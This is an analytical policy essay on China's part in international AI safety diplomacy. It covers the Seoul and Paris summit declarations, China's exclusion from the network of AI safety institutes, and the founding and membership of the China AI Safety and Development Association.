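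**China prefers the United Nations.** On 1 July, less than six weeks after Seoul, the General Assembly adopted a resolution China had introduced on international cooperation to build AI capacity. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) takes this as a sign that China favours UN-led frameworks over agreements it thinks the West dominates. But China already had this preference in November 2023, when it signed a declaration at a summit that Britain had organised outside the UN, so the preference can't explain why it signed that text and not the next. At most, having its own UN resolution under way might have made another Western-led text seem less worthwhile.

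**Poor relations with the hosts** is the explanation with the weakest evidence. Britain had also hosted Bletchley, and China signed there despite a public row about alleged Chinese spying. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada describes South Korea as cautiously trying to engage China, and reports that the president's office hoped this would open the way for Chinese leaders to attend future summits. Beijing was also engaging with Western governments on AI. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which Concordia AI published a week before the summit, notes that China had issued a joint statement on AI governance with France and was pursuing an intergovernmental dialogue on the subject with the United States. Bad relations could still have contributed in ways that diplomats kept private, but neither host's account of the summit indicates that they did.

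An objection to the text is therefore the best of these explanations, though only by elimination and a comparison of wording. It also affects how much can be inferred from China's other signatures. If Beijing regarded summit declarations as publicity with no drawbacks, it would have signed in Seoul, where it was the only government listed as present that did not. It evidently saw some drawback in the ministers' statement, or too little benefit. This counts against the strongest version of the presence reading, in which China signs any declaration because none of them matter.

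The influence reading explains China's decision better than the engagement reading does, because it predicts a refusal of this kind. The engagement reading does not easily explain why a government chiefly worried about engineered weapons and runaway models would pass up a chance to help define when those risks become severe, in a document that would have required very little of it. Chinese officials may have shared the worry but declined to sign because they distrusted the process.

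### The military summit in September

A second meeting in Seoul adds to the confusion. On 9 and 10 September 2024, South Korea hosted a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) with Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya. It was part of a separate series that began in The Hague in 2023. Representatives of 96 countries attended, and 61 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. About 30 countries, including China, did not.

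The Blueprint was about military AI. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reported that its supporters agreed that people must keep appropriate control over the use of force and that countries should assess the risks of military AI. They also wanted to stop terrorists and others from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction. The passage on keeping humans in charge of decisions on nuclear weapons got most of the attention. Fortune ran an AFP report under the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), and GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) also linked China's refusal to that passage. The Fortune headline is misleading because the Blueprint was non-binding and didn't ban anything. Declining to sign a long document also doesn't show which passage a government objected to.

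Western commentators proposed several motives. The Asia Pacific Foundation reported suspicions that China wanted to remain free to build AI into its military as fast as the United States, while American chip controls were holding it back. It also noted that Chinese officials in Seoul had drawn attention to their own Global AI Governance Initiative. An analyst quoted by Fox News thought China was "always wary" of international agreements it had not helped to design, and saw them as attempts to constrain it. "Always" is an overstatement, because China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the REAIM series' first text, a modest "call to action" issued in The Hague, though it had organised neither meeting.

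Most of this has little bearing on why China did not sign in May. The AI safety summits exclude military uses, so a wish to keep military options open can't explain why China declined to sign a statement on civilian models. India and Israel signed the ministers' statement in May but not the Blueprint in September, so governments were judging the two documents on separate grounds. China was one of about 30 holdouts in September, but in May it was the only holdout among the governments listed as attending.

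In both the AI safety summits and the military summits, China endorsed a general opening text and then declined a more detailed sequel. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the change between the two military summits as a move from "creating shared understanding" towards action, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, similarly described the May summit as the start of a phase of "concrete steps". This pattern gives some support to the view that China's difficulty in May was with the text. But it is only a second case, and it doesn't rule out a problem with Britain and South Korea, which were among the hosts on both occasions.

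## Why is China outside the network of AI safety institutes?

The hosts of the Seoul summit did not invite China to the leaders' session on 21 May 2024, where the institute network began. The leaders attached a Statement of Intent on AI safety science to their declaration, in which they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced the network at the same summit. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the leaders set no specific goals for it and listed only activities that cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research and developing tests of models together.

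The network's first members differed slightly from the statement's signatories. Germany and Italy signed but took part only through the European Union, and Kenya became the tenth member without signing. In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, published the week the network first met, Elmgren and Guest conclude from Kenya's case that a missing signature would not necessarily have kept China out.

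### What the members do together

The US commerce and state departments hosted that meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, and the American institute became the network's first chair. A U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet describes a technical working meeting of government experts, AI developers, academics and civil society groups. The ten members agreed on four areas of work: safety research, best practices for testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and wider inclusion and information sharing.

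Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had already led the network's first joint test. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when working from a fixed set of information. They wanted to learn how institutes in different countries could test a model consistently, and found that small differences in method could affect the results. The exercise did not test for dangerous capabilities or require secret information.

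The members also drew up a shared research agenda on synthetic content (AI-generated images, sound and text), which criminals can use for fraud and sexual abuse. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for this research. The members also agreed in a joint statement that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible, among other things.

Chinese institutes could have joined most of this work without learning anything sensitive, but the US government had reason to keep China out because it also wanted a national advantage. In the same fact sheet, it announced a task force to test models for security risks and "prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation". The American institute led the task force, which included the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. CSIS had recommended the network partly as an opportunity to extend US leadership in AI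 governance.

### Three explanations for China's absence

In February 2025, DigiChina reported three explanations that observers had offered in private. China may have been slow to create an institute because of bureaucratic friction or because it had no precedent for one. The organisers may have wanted a group of like-minded partners. Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited to join. DigiChina concluded that "the back story remains unclear", and no government involved appears to have explained it since.

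There is good evidence that China was slow to set up a national institute. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for one in July 2024 so that China could take part in the growing network, but CnAISDA did not appear until seven months later. Elmgren and Guest thought rivalry was one obstacle. The new local bodies in Beijing and Shanghai both seemed to want to become the national institute, and the Beijing one abbreviated its name to "Beijing-AISI". Elmgren and Guest suspected similar manoeuvring inside the party and the state over a national institute's location, staff and goals. Foreign institutes differed too much to provide a standard design that could settle the argument.

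China's delay in setting up an institute can't alone explain its absence, however. DigiChina thought the lack of an institute had at least partly kept China from joining, but the organisers invited Australia and Kenya, which had no institute in November 2024 either. China has had a counterpart since February 2025 and is still not a member.

There is more direct evidence that China was excluded. Elmgren and Guest state that China was not invited to the San Francisco meeting. Two months before it, ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* called China the biggest AI power missing from the list of participants. Raimondo told the reporters that the organisers were "still trying to figure out exactly who else might come in terms of scientists". She also said that every country ought to be able to agree to prevent the use of AI in nuclear weapons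 and bioterrorism. She therefore saw a common interest with China, but she spoke of scientists attending a meeting, not of their government joining the network.

This evidence makes exclusion the most likely of the three explanations, but nobody has published an account of the decision or said whether China asked to join. Much of the research also comes from the same few people. Elmgren and Guest co-wrote the Carnegie paper on CnAISDA, and Guest co-wrote the main paper on the network's membership.

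The third explanation, that officials feared embarrassment, is the hardest to check, but Elmgren and Guest find it plausible. Britain and the United States had invented the safety institute, and Japan had even named its own with the English words, spelled out in Japanese script. It would be awkward for a country that wants to lead in AI governance to copy this model in order to join a Western-led network, and more awkward still if the network then turned it away. But officials would have worried about this only if they already expected a refusal, so the fear may have been a consequence of exclusion. The fear had also faded by the Paris summit, when CnAISDA's backers openly presented it as China's equivalent of a safety institute, although China had no seat in the network.

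*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) raises China's preference for the United Nations in discussing the institutes' relationship with China. That preference may also have lowered China's interest in the network, though it had not kept China away from the summits.

If the organisers chose to leave China out of the network, its absence is poor evidence of how seriously Beijing takes the risks of AI. Nor is it evidence that China refused to cooperate on testing, because there is no sign that anyone offered it the chance.

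### Should the members admit China?

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) discussed the question most fully in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published shortly before the San Francisco meeting. They favoured a wider network because no country is immune to autonomous cyberattacks or AI-aided weapons. China develops models close to the frontier, so without it the members can agree on good testing practice for only some of the laboratories that matter. A larger membership would also bring more resources and legitimacy, and make conflicting national standards less likely.

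*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) outlines a narrower proposal, in which China would join the institutes' work on standards for processes and management, such as plans for responding to and recovering from an AI incident. Such standards could build trust between China and the United States and give both a minimum level of safety without either having to reveal how its models work.

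Another argument for involving China is that governments may not be able to start cooperating at short notice. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of permissive action links, devices that help prevent the accidental or unauthorised launch of nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and earlier contact between the two sides' experts helped make that possible. A lack of such contact impeded sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. RAND concludes that American experts may need to get to know their Chinese counterparts on AI now. The Americans might also learn from China, since all three of its AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still discussing.

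The reply to RAND's argument is that China does not have to join the network for any of this. RAND had in mind meetings and contact with existing Chinese institutions, which the United States could arrange while China stayed outside.

Leakage is the main objection to admitting China, because research that makes AI safer can also make it more capable. RAND gives several examples. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can improve its behaviour, but it can also make the model follow Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can assist a cyberattack can also be used to train a model to assist one. Research into the inner workings of models has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips. More reliable systems might also lead a military to depend on AI that is still not reliable enough. American officials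 similarly feared that better control over Pakistan's nuclear weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness.

One answer is that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND partly accepts this, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress becomes much faster.

A stronger answer is that the network has little need to handle the most sensitive information. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted kinds of information into three groups, based on whether they might include a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build or misuse a powerful model.

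| Share with the network | Decide case by case | Keep from the network by default |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from setting up an institute | Early research on safety and testing | Test results before a model's release |
| Standards for testing and managing risk | Forecasts of capabilities and risks | Access to unreleased models |
| Testing software | Detailed testing methods | Model weights and other company secrets |
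| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results after a model's release | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Thurnherr drew up these groups for the existing network, which excludes China. The information in the last column would therefore be withheld from Kenya and France too, though Britain and the United States might share some of it with trusted allies individually. Adan and colleagues also advised against giving the whole network access to unreleased models. Sharing the information in the first column poses little risk, and Chinese organisations already have some of it. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Inspect, the British institute's testing software.

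China's membership would matter most for the middle column. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers need methods that draw out abilities it does not show in ordinary use. Institutes have good reason to compare these methods, but a rival or a criminal could use them too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) likewise finds it more useful to weigh the risks of cooperation separately for each area of research than to accept or reject cooperation as a whole.

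The other objection is that admitting China could **weaken trust among the members**. CSIS warned that any expansion could make the network less nimble and consensus harder to reach. Thurnherr and Adan et al. both point out that AI developers, which voluntarily let the American and British institutes test their models, might offer less if they expected the results to be shared more widely.

Adan and colleagues propose tiers of membership to address this problem. As an associate member, China could join working groups and see some shared material but would have no vote. Alternatively, the network could leave out the Chinese government and admit particular institutions or scientists as observers. Projects with a fixed end date would suit such partners, because a failed collaboration would end with the project.

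The proposal addresses the members' worries better than it addresses China's. China demands an equal say in AI governance, so it might refuse a junior seat. A refusal would be some evidence that it cares more about its standing than about dangerous models, because a government mainly worried about the models would have a reason to accept.

CSIS suggested a different entry test, which would require new members to show enough expertise and capacity to contribute. China would pass this test more easily than some of the first ten members, so the obstacle to its membership is political.

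### Contact without membership

Chinese experts have worked with members of the network even though China is not in it. DigiChina reports that some of them joined part of the San Francisco meeting, and the US fact sheet mentions "scientists from non-Network governments" without naming any. The British institute had met Beijing-AISI in October 2024. According to Singer and colleagues, Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed laboratory, on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Of these contacts, this is the closest to the network's own joint testing.

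The most substantial collaboration has been the International AI Safety Report, published in full in January 2025. The British institute ran the project, so the Chinese experts who advised on the report or helped write it were working on many of the network's questions under one of its leading members. But they were assessing scientific evidence, which is easier to do with a rival than testing models together. The report is good evidence that Chinese and Western scientists can describe the dangers jointly, but weaker evidence that their governments could share test results.

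Foreign institutes that want more contact have several possible Chinese partners. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by Elmgren and Guest for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), matches Chinese bodies to the work of a safety institute, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory to research and testing and the national committee TC260 to standards. Elmgren and Guest thought that talking to these bodies about narrow questions, such as how to measure whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, could bring many of the benefits of dealing with an official institute. But foreigners have to judge for themselves which Chinese organisations have influence.

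In March 2025 the United States made some of this contact harder by adding BAAI to its Entity List. The listing prohibits organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. The US government generally justifies such listings by citing an organisation's ties to a foreign military. BAAI is one of the institutions that make up CnAISDA, so the listing also affects China's designated partner for foreign safety institutes.

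According to AI Frontiers, the Entity List does not forbid non-commercial contact, but its limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI. An American researcher might reasonably wonder whether explaining a testing method to BAAI counts as transferring technology. AI Frontiers described a "chilling effect" as certain, but this was a prediction rather than a count of cancelled projects.

A dispute a year later shows how American lists can disrupt scientific exchange. In March 2026 Chinese scientific bodies announced a boycott of a leading AI conference after it barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing a US sanctions list. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* reports that 16 Chinese societies then jointly declared that they opposed "academic barriers" and exclusive "small circles".

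### The network in late 2026

The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. The UK government presented the change as a "re-focus" on the science of measuring and testing AI, while MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

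The members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a major machine learning conference, and completed their first best-practice guidance. It explains how independent testers can choose what to measure, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The members plan to work next on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members as in 2024.

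The new focus makes China's exclusion less harmful to safety, because the network publishes its guidance and Chinese testers can follow it. But China has no part in writing it, and someone who holds the influence reading would expect Beijing to mind this a good deal.

A narrower, more technical network might have been easier for China to join if American policy had stayed the same. But President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and the American institute's founding director resigned soon afterwards. The administration also gutted the aid agency that was to provide $3.8 million for the network's research. The institute has a new name but kept many of its functions, and the United States remains a member of the network. But Singer and colleagues saw little American interest in working with CnAISDA, given the fear of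 leaks and proposed legislation to restrict joint AI research with China.

By August 2026 Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese camps, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), a trade press report. Kenya already belongs to the institute network, and AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026), a newsletter article, also lists it among the founding signatories of WAICO, the organisation that China hosts in Shanghai. A US government that wants countries like Kenya to choose is unlikely to support China's admission to the network.

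There is no public sign that China has applied to join or that the members have invited it. When Adan and colleagues wrote in 2024, the network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible, so China could have approached the members privately without leaving a record. In February 2025 DigiChina thought that the launch of CnAISDA might make membership possible, but expected opposition to Chinese participation to persist.

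## What did China's signature in Paris commit it to?

China was back among the signatories in February 2025, less than nine months after Seoul. It sent a far more senior official to Paris than it had sent to Bletchley, and it signed a statement that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Hallam (2025) reported for DW, in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, that some observers were surprised. China's conduct in Seoul explains their surprise. But the Paris text gave Beijing much less to object to, because it left out almost everything about severe risk.

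### Xi's special representative

Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and member of the Communist Party's Political Bureau, led China's delegation as President Xi Jinping's special representative. Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a technology policy newsletter article, notes that China had sent only a vice minister to Bletchley, and that he did not have the title of special representative.

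Diplomacy partly explains his rank. When Xi visited France in May 2024, China said in a joint statement that it was willing to attend the French summit, and the foreign ministry presented Zhang's trip as fulfilling that agreement. The summit also drew several dozen heads of state, so sending another vice minister might have looked like a snub to the hosts.

Zhang oversees industry, information technology and workplace safety. Geopolitechs found that on earlier visits to robot makers, car plants and universities, he had mostly urged people to use AI in manufacturing. Beijing had sent a senior official who was not known for concern about losing control of AI.

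According to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), Zhang said China would work with others to "promote development, safeguard security, share achievements" in AI. He promoted Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, called for AI to be developed for good and for its benefits to reach more people, and invited programmers to a conference in Shanghai. The state news agency's summary does not mention catastrophic harm or human control of AI, which Wu Zhaohui had raised at Bletchley. Zhang may have said more than this short summary includes, but these were the points Beijing chose to publicise.

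### The Paris text beside the Bletchley text

The table compares what the signatories of the two documents wrote about severe risk and related subjects.

| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Nothing |
| Loss of control | A possible source of "substantial risks" | Nothing |
| Misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Signatories "especially concerned" | Nothing |
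| Duties of developers | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | Signatories "note the voluntary commitments" made at earlier summits |
| Duties of governments | To build "respective risk-based policies" | None on severe risk; signatories see a need for "a global reflection" that includes safety |
| Research | A "network of scientific research on frontier AI safety" | Observatories on jobs and energy, and a planned UN scientific panel on AI |
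| False information | A risk that frontier AI may amplify | A promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" |

The last row contains the only use of the word "risk" in the Paris statement. China could easily make the promise in that row, since its rules already require developers to control what their models say about politics. The signatories did not define "information integrity", so a censor could claim to be protecting it.

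The Paris statement also left out the thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by the time of the Paris summit. China had not joined that plan, so the omission let it sign without changing its position. The statement it signed commended the Seoul summit, where China had signed nothing.

In their clearest undertaking on governance, signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a United Nations Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which the General Assembly had already agreed to in its Global Digital Compact. China had named progress on that compact as one of its aims for the summit. Signing did not oblige China to contribute to a platform supporting AI in the public interest, which the statement attributes to unnamed "founding members", though the platform is sometimes counted among the signatories' promises, including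 by CSIS.

Much of the rest resembles what Chinese officials were already asking for. The signatories stressed "capacity-building" for developing countries, the subject of China's UN resolution the previous July. They favoured open AI models "in compliance with countries frameworks", which leaves each government's rules intact. They also listed the 2025 World AI Conference, which China hosts in Shanghai, among the "next AI milestones".

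China did accept some language that suited it less. The statement refers to AI that is "human rights based" and to respect for human rights law, and Chinese practice on human rights is far from this language. It also acknowledges the work of the G7 and the Council of Europe, neither of which includes China. But China had signed similar language at Bletchley, and acknowledging another group's work does not mean following it. Signing required almost no concessions from a government that wanted to avoid obligations on frontier AI.

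### How many countries signed?

Reports put the number of signatories anywhere from 58 to 64. The Prime Minister of Canada published the statement with a numbered list of 60 signatories, including China. They are 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives the right total but calls all 60 countries.

The higher figures probably reflect late additions. BOOM's *India, France Lead AI Summit as US, UK Refuse to Sign Declaration* reported the original 58 and said more might join. Climate Action counted 63 signatories (61 countries and the same two organisations), which would mean three countries had joined. This would also explain why some outlets reported 61 countries, although CSIS used 61 for countries and blocs together. The count of 64 in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach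 to AI* could reflect another late signature or a mistake.

### Why Washington and London refused

Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain its decision. The best public guide is Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris. He begins, in Roll Call's transcript *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), by saying that his subject is AI opportunity and that safety was the theme of an earlier conference. He then makes four points: American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", heavy regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and it should create jobs. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* quotes his best-known line, that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

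According to Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Vance added that he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", a qualification that is often omitted. He mainly criticized European rules on online content and data protection, which the Paris statement would not have extended to American companies. His speech therefore explains Washington's general attitude better than its objection to the statement. The reported complaints about multilateralism and inclusivity relate more directly to the statement's wording.

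Vance also attacked China without naming it. Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* quotes him accusing hostile adversaries of using AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech". Hallam quotes his warning that partnering with authoritarian suppliers "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". An administration with this view had little reason to want a joint declaration with Beijing, though nobody has shown that China's signature influenced its decision not to sign.

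Britain gave a different reason. A government spokesperson told the BBC that it "agreed with much" of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Five months later, a junior minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She also noted that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

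Not everyone believed Britain's stated reason for not signing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, John Tasioulas attributed the refusal to alignment with the United States and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Downing Street denied following Washington. The official reason fits the document, in which national security never comes up, but Britain could have signed a weak text and asked for a stronger one next time. A wish to stay close to the new American administration would explain why it didn't.

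### What Beijing made of it

On 12 February Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, said the signature showed a "positive attitude toward promoting development and global governance of AI", without mentioning safety in that sentence. He also claimed that the summit "spoke highly" of China's work on its UN resolution, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025). Delegates may have praised that work in conversation or speeches, but the signatories' statement only acknowledges "United Nations General Assembly Resolutions" in a long list and does not name that resolution or China.

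A reporter then asked Guo about Vance's remarks and the American refusal to sign. Guo said China took AI safety and security seriously and opposed drawing ideological lines and "overstretching the concept of national security". He did not criticise the United States for refusing.

State media went further. In the China Daily article *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025), analysts argue that America's absence made Xi's governance initiative more relevant. Cao contrasts an "America first" approach with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap, freely available model had shaken markets a few weeks earlier, and reports that access to American technology would not be open to all. But Vance had told his audience that America "wants to partner with all of you", though on terms that suited Washington.

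CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025), from the state broadcaster's English-language service, relied on two Western critics. Andrew Dudfield of the British fact-checking charity Full Fact complained that Britain had not signed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wanted more "focus and urgency" and called Paris a "missed opportunity". He was criticising the summit, including the approach that China had just endorsed, but CGTN placed his words straight after its account of the American position, where they look like criticism of the refusal to sign. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had even urged countries not to sign because the declaration was too vague.

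### Cooperation, convenience or a gift

*AI summit in Paris* (2025), a report from the German news service Table.Media, ran under a headline that China "shows signs of cooperation". This is fair in a limited sense, because China sent a senior politician, accepted language it had not written and joined dozens of governments with which it disagrees about much else. It is harder to describe this as cooperation on safety, because the text did not call for any cooperation on frontier models.

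Two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, committed to more than their government did. They joined Zhipu AI in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which companies promise to publish a framework for managing severe risks. An attendee of side events in Paris reports in Geopolitechs that the organisers added the names to their website two days before the summit without announcing it. If Beijing had wanted to use the summit to advertise Chinese concern about dangerous models, these pledges and CnAISDA, which Chinese institutions launched at a side event, would have served that purpose better than the statement.

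The text gives more support to a second interpretation, that China signed because the statement was convenient. The statement prioritizes development, access and the UN, much as Chinese diplomats do. These priorities weren't exclusively Chinese, however. France was courting investment and Indian support, Brazil and Kenya also signed, and any government with similar interests would have found the statement just as agreeable. China's signature also doesn't prove that its officials were indifferent to severe risk, since the statement had no passage on the subject.

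Basu (2026) takes a third view in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, arguing that the change in American policy reinforced China's rise in AI diplomacy. He cites Vance's speech, cuts to American cyber diplomacy and US withdrawal from bodies that promote digital rights. Meanwhile, China was offering development and a larger role for the UN, and Basu thinks it hopes to win support for state control of technology in return.

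In Paris, at least, China's gain looks more like luck than planning. China had said it was willing to attend nine months earlier, when Joe Biden was still president. Geopolitechs found that Vance's attack on European regulation shocked some Chinese attendees, who had assumed that the United States and the EU agreed on AI safety. A few now saw a chance for China and Europe to work together, but most remained sceptical because the two differ on ideology and policy. The gain was also limited. Basu wrote in May 2026 that Beijing had still not won wholesale support among developing countries, many of which also see value in liberal norms and human rights safeguards.

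### If signing proves seriousness, what does refusing prove?

Anyone who takes the Paris signature as proof that China is serious about AI risk has to explain the two refusals. A refusal does not prove that a government is unserious, because the government could show its seriousness in other ways. But a signature is evidence of seriousness only if serious governments are more likely to sign than unserious ones, and in that case a refusal is at least slight evidence of the opposite.

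With a text this mild, a refusal to sign should be stronger evidence of a government's seriousness than a signature. If, for illustration, 90% of serious governments and 80% of unserious ones would sign, a signature multiplies the odds that a government is serious by only 1.125 (90 divided by 80). A refusal halves those odds, because only 10% of serious governments would refuse, compared with 20% of unserious ones.

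Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration reveals little about how seriously its officials took catastrophic risk. Britain had founded the summit series and commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and its institute tested frontier models. Its stated complaint was that the declaration did too little on security, and even if the real reason was loyalty to Washington, that wouldn't show a lack of concern about catastrophic risk. The new American administration did play down safety, but the evidence for that is Vance's speech, which would be just as strong if he had signed.

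The United States, which had not signed the Paris statement, endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, as did China. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* explains the change by arguing that the Paris statement could have led to supranational constraints, while New Delhi remained voluntary. But the Paris text was also non-binding, so the two differed less than this suggests. The American delegation in New Delhi was still promoting what Basu calls American "dominance" of AI technology, so its signature did not signal a new concern about safety.

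The comparison therefore undermines both the claim that signing made China serious and the suggestion in Chinese state media that it made China more responsible than the United States. It also can't show that China was insincere, because the signature is weak evidence either way.

The Seoul ministers' statement is a better comparison because it addressed severe risk. Britain and the United States signed it but refused to sign the Paris statement, while China signed only the Paris statement. On paper, China chose the text that committed it to less on frontier safety. That is consistent with a government more interested in development and international standing than in shared limits on dangerous models, though distrust of the process may also have kept China from signing in Seoul.

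## What is the China AI Safety and Development Association for?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has so far mainly given foreign institutes and experts a Chinese counterpart to talk to. A group of Chinese research institutions launched it on 11 February 2025 at a side event to the Paris summit, and its backers presented it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. At the launch, the group called for early warnings about AI systems that could threaten human survival, a severe risk of the kind left out of the Paris statement that China's government signed. CnAISDA can call on some of China's most respected AI experts, but there is no public sign that it has its own staff or money, and Western analysts disagree about how much such a body can matter.

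### Rival bids and a compromise

When the Communist Party's leaders called for an AI safety supervision system at the Third Plenum in July 2024, many observers took the wording as a hint that China would create an institute to test frontier models at home, AI Frontiers reports. China instead got "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". The leaders had put the call alongside major public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, according to Singer and colleagues. A senior official in Jiangsu province then wrote about the goal in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, and called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. His article shows that at least one official thought the goal covered frontier AI, though a provincial official doesn't make national policy.

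Several groups had wanted to become the national institute. Besides the new bodies in Beijing and Shanghai, there was an anonymous website, first archived in September 2024, that used the Chinese name CnAISDA has now. DigiChina found no person or organisation named on the site. That autumn, experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced its official counterpart. Singer and colleagues describe months of rumours about what form the institute would take and who would lead it.

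A coalition spared the government from having to choose a single institution. Singer and colleagues think this was the point of the design, since it raised the standing of several institutions at once and let the party decide later who should regulate frontier AI. Geopolitechs, whose writer attended side events in Paris, suggests the arrangement might simply show that no Chinese institution led the field on AI safety, and that the government either had not settled on an approach or preferred to leave things as they were. Both readings treat the coalition as a compromise and imply that Beijing had put off the harder decision about domestic testing.

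Neither the Beijing institute (Beijing-AISI) nor its Shanghai rival became a member of the CnAISDA coalition. However, Zeng Yi, who directs Beijing-AISI, is one of CnAISDA's listed experts, and the part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences where he is a professor is a member.

It took longer to establish who in government backed the association. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who announced it, wrote that it had government support but named no ministry. Singer and colleagues suggested in June 2025 that the backer might be the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans China's economy. A month later Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre at the commission, told a Shanghai audience that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls this the first public confirmation by an official. Huo did not say that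 the commission was the backer, but his appearance makes it the most likely one. Economic planners would also have an obvious interest in a safety body with "development" in its name.

### The members and the people

CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
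- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which sits under the industry ministry

Several of the association's members already tested AI models before they joined. CCID's membership surprised Singer and colleagues because it had played only a small part in international discussions of AI. CCID provides support services to industry bodies, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor association, and has an arm that works with the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to handle administration or to represent industry among members more concerned with safety. Its military work, like the American trade restrictions on BAAI, gives foreign institutes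 a reason to be careful about what they share.

No public account names a director of the association. At the launch, its website listed ten experts without giving their roles. Tsinghua is the closest thing the association has to a headquarters, since the association's address and telephone number are there and Tsinghua professors have led its main events. AI Frontiers names Fu Ying, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua among the association's leaders. Fu has been the main public spokesperson, but Singer and colleagues could not find her on the website.

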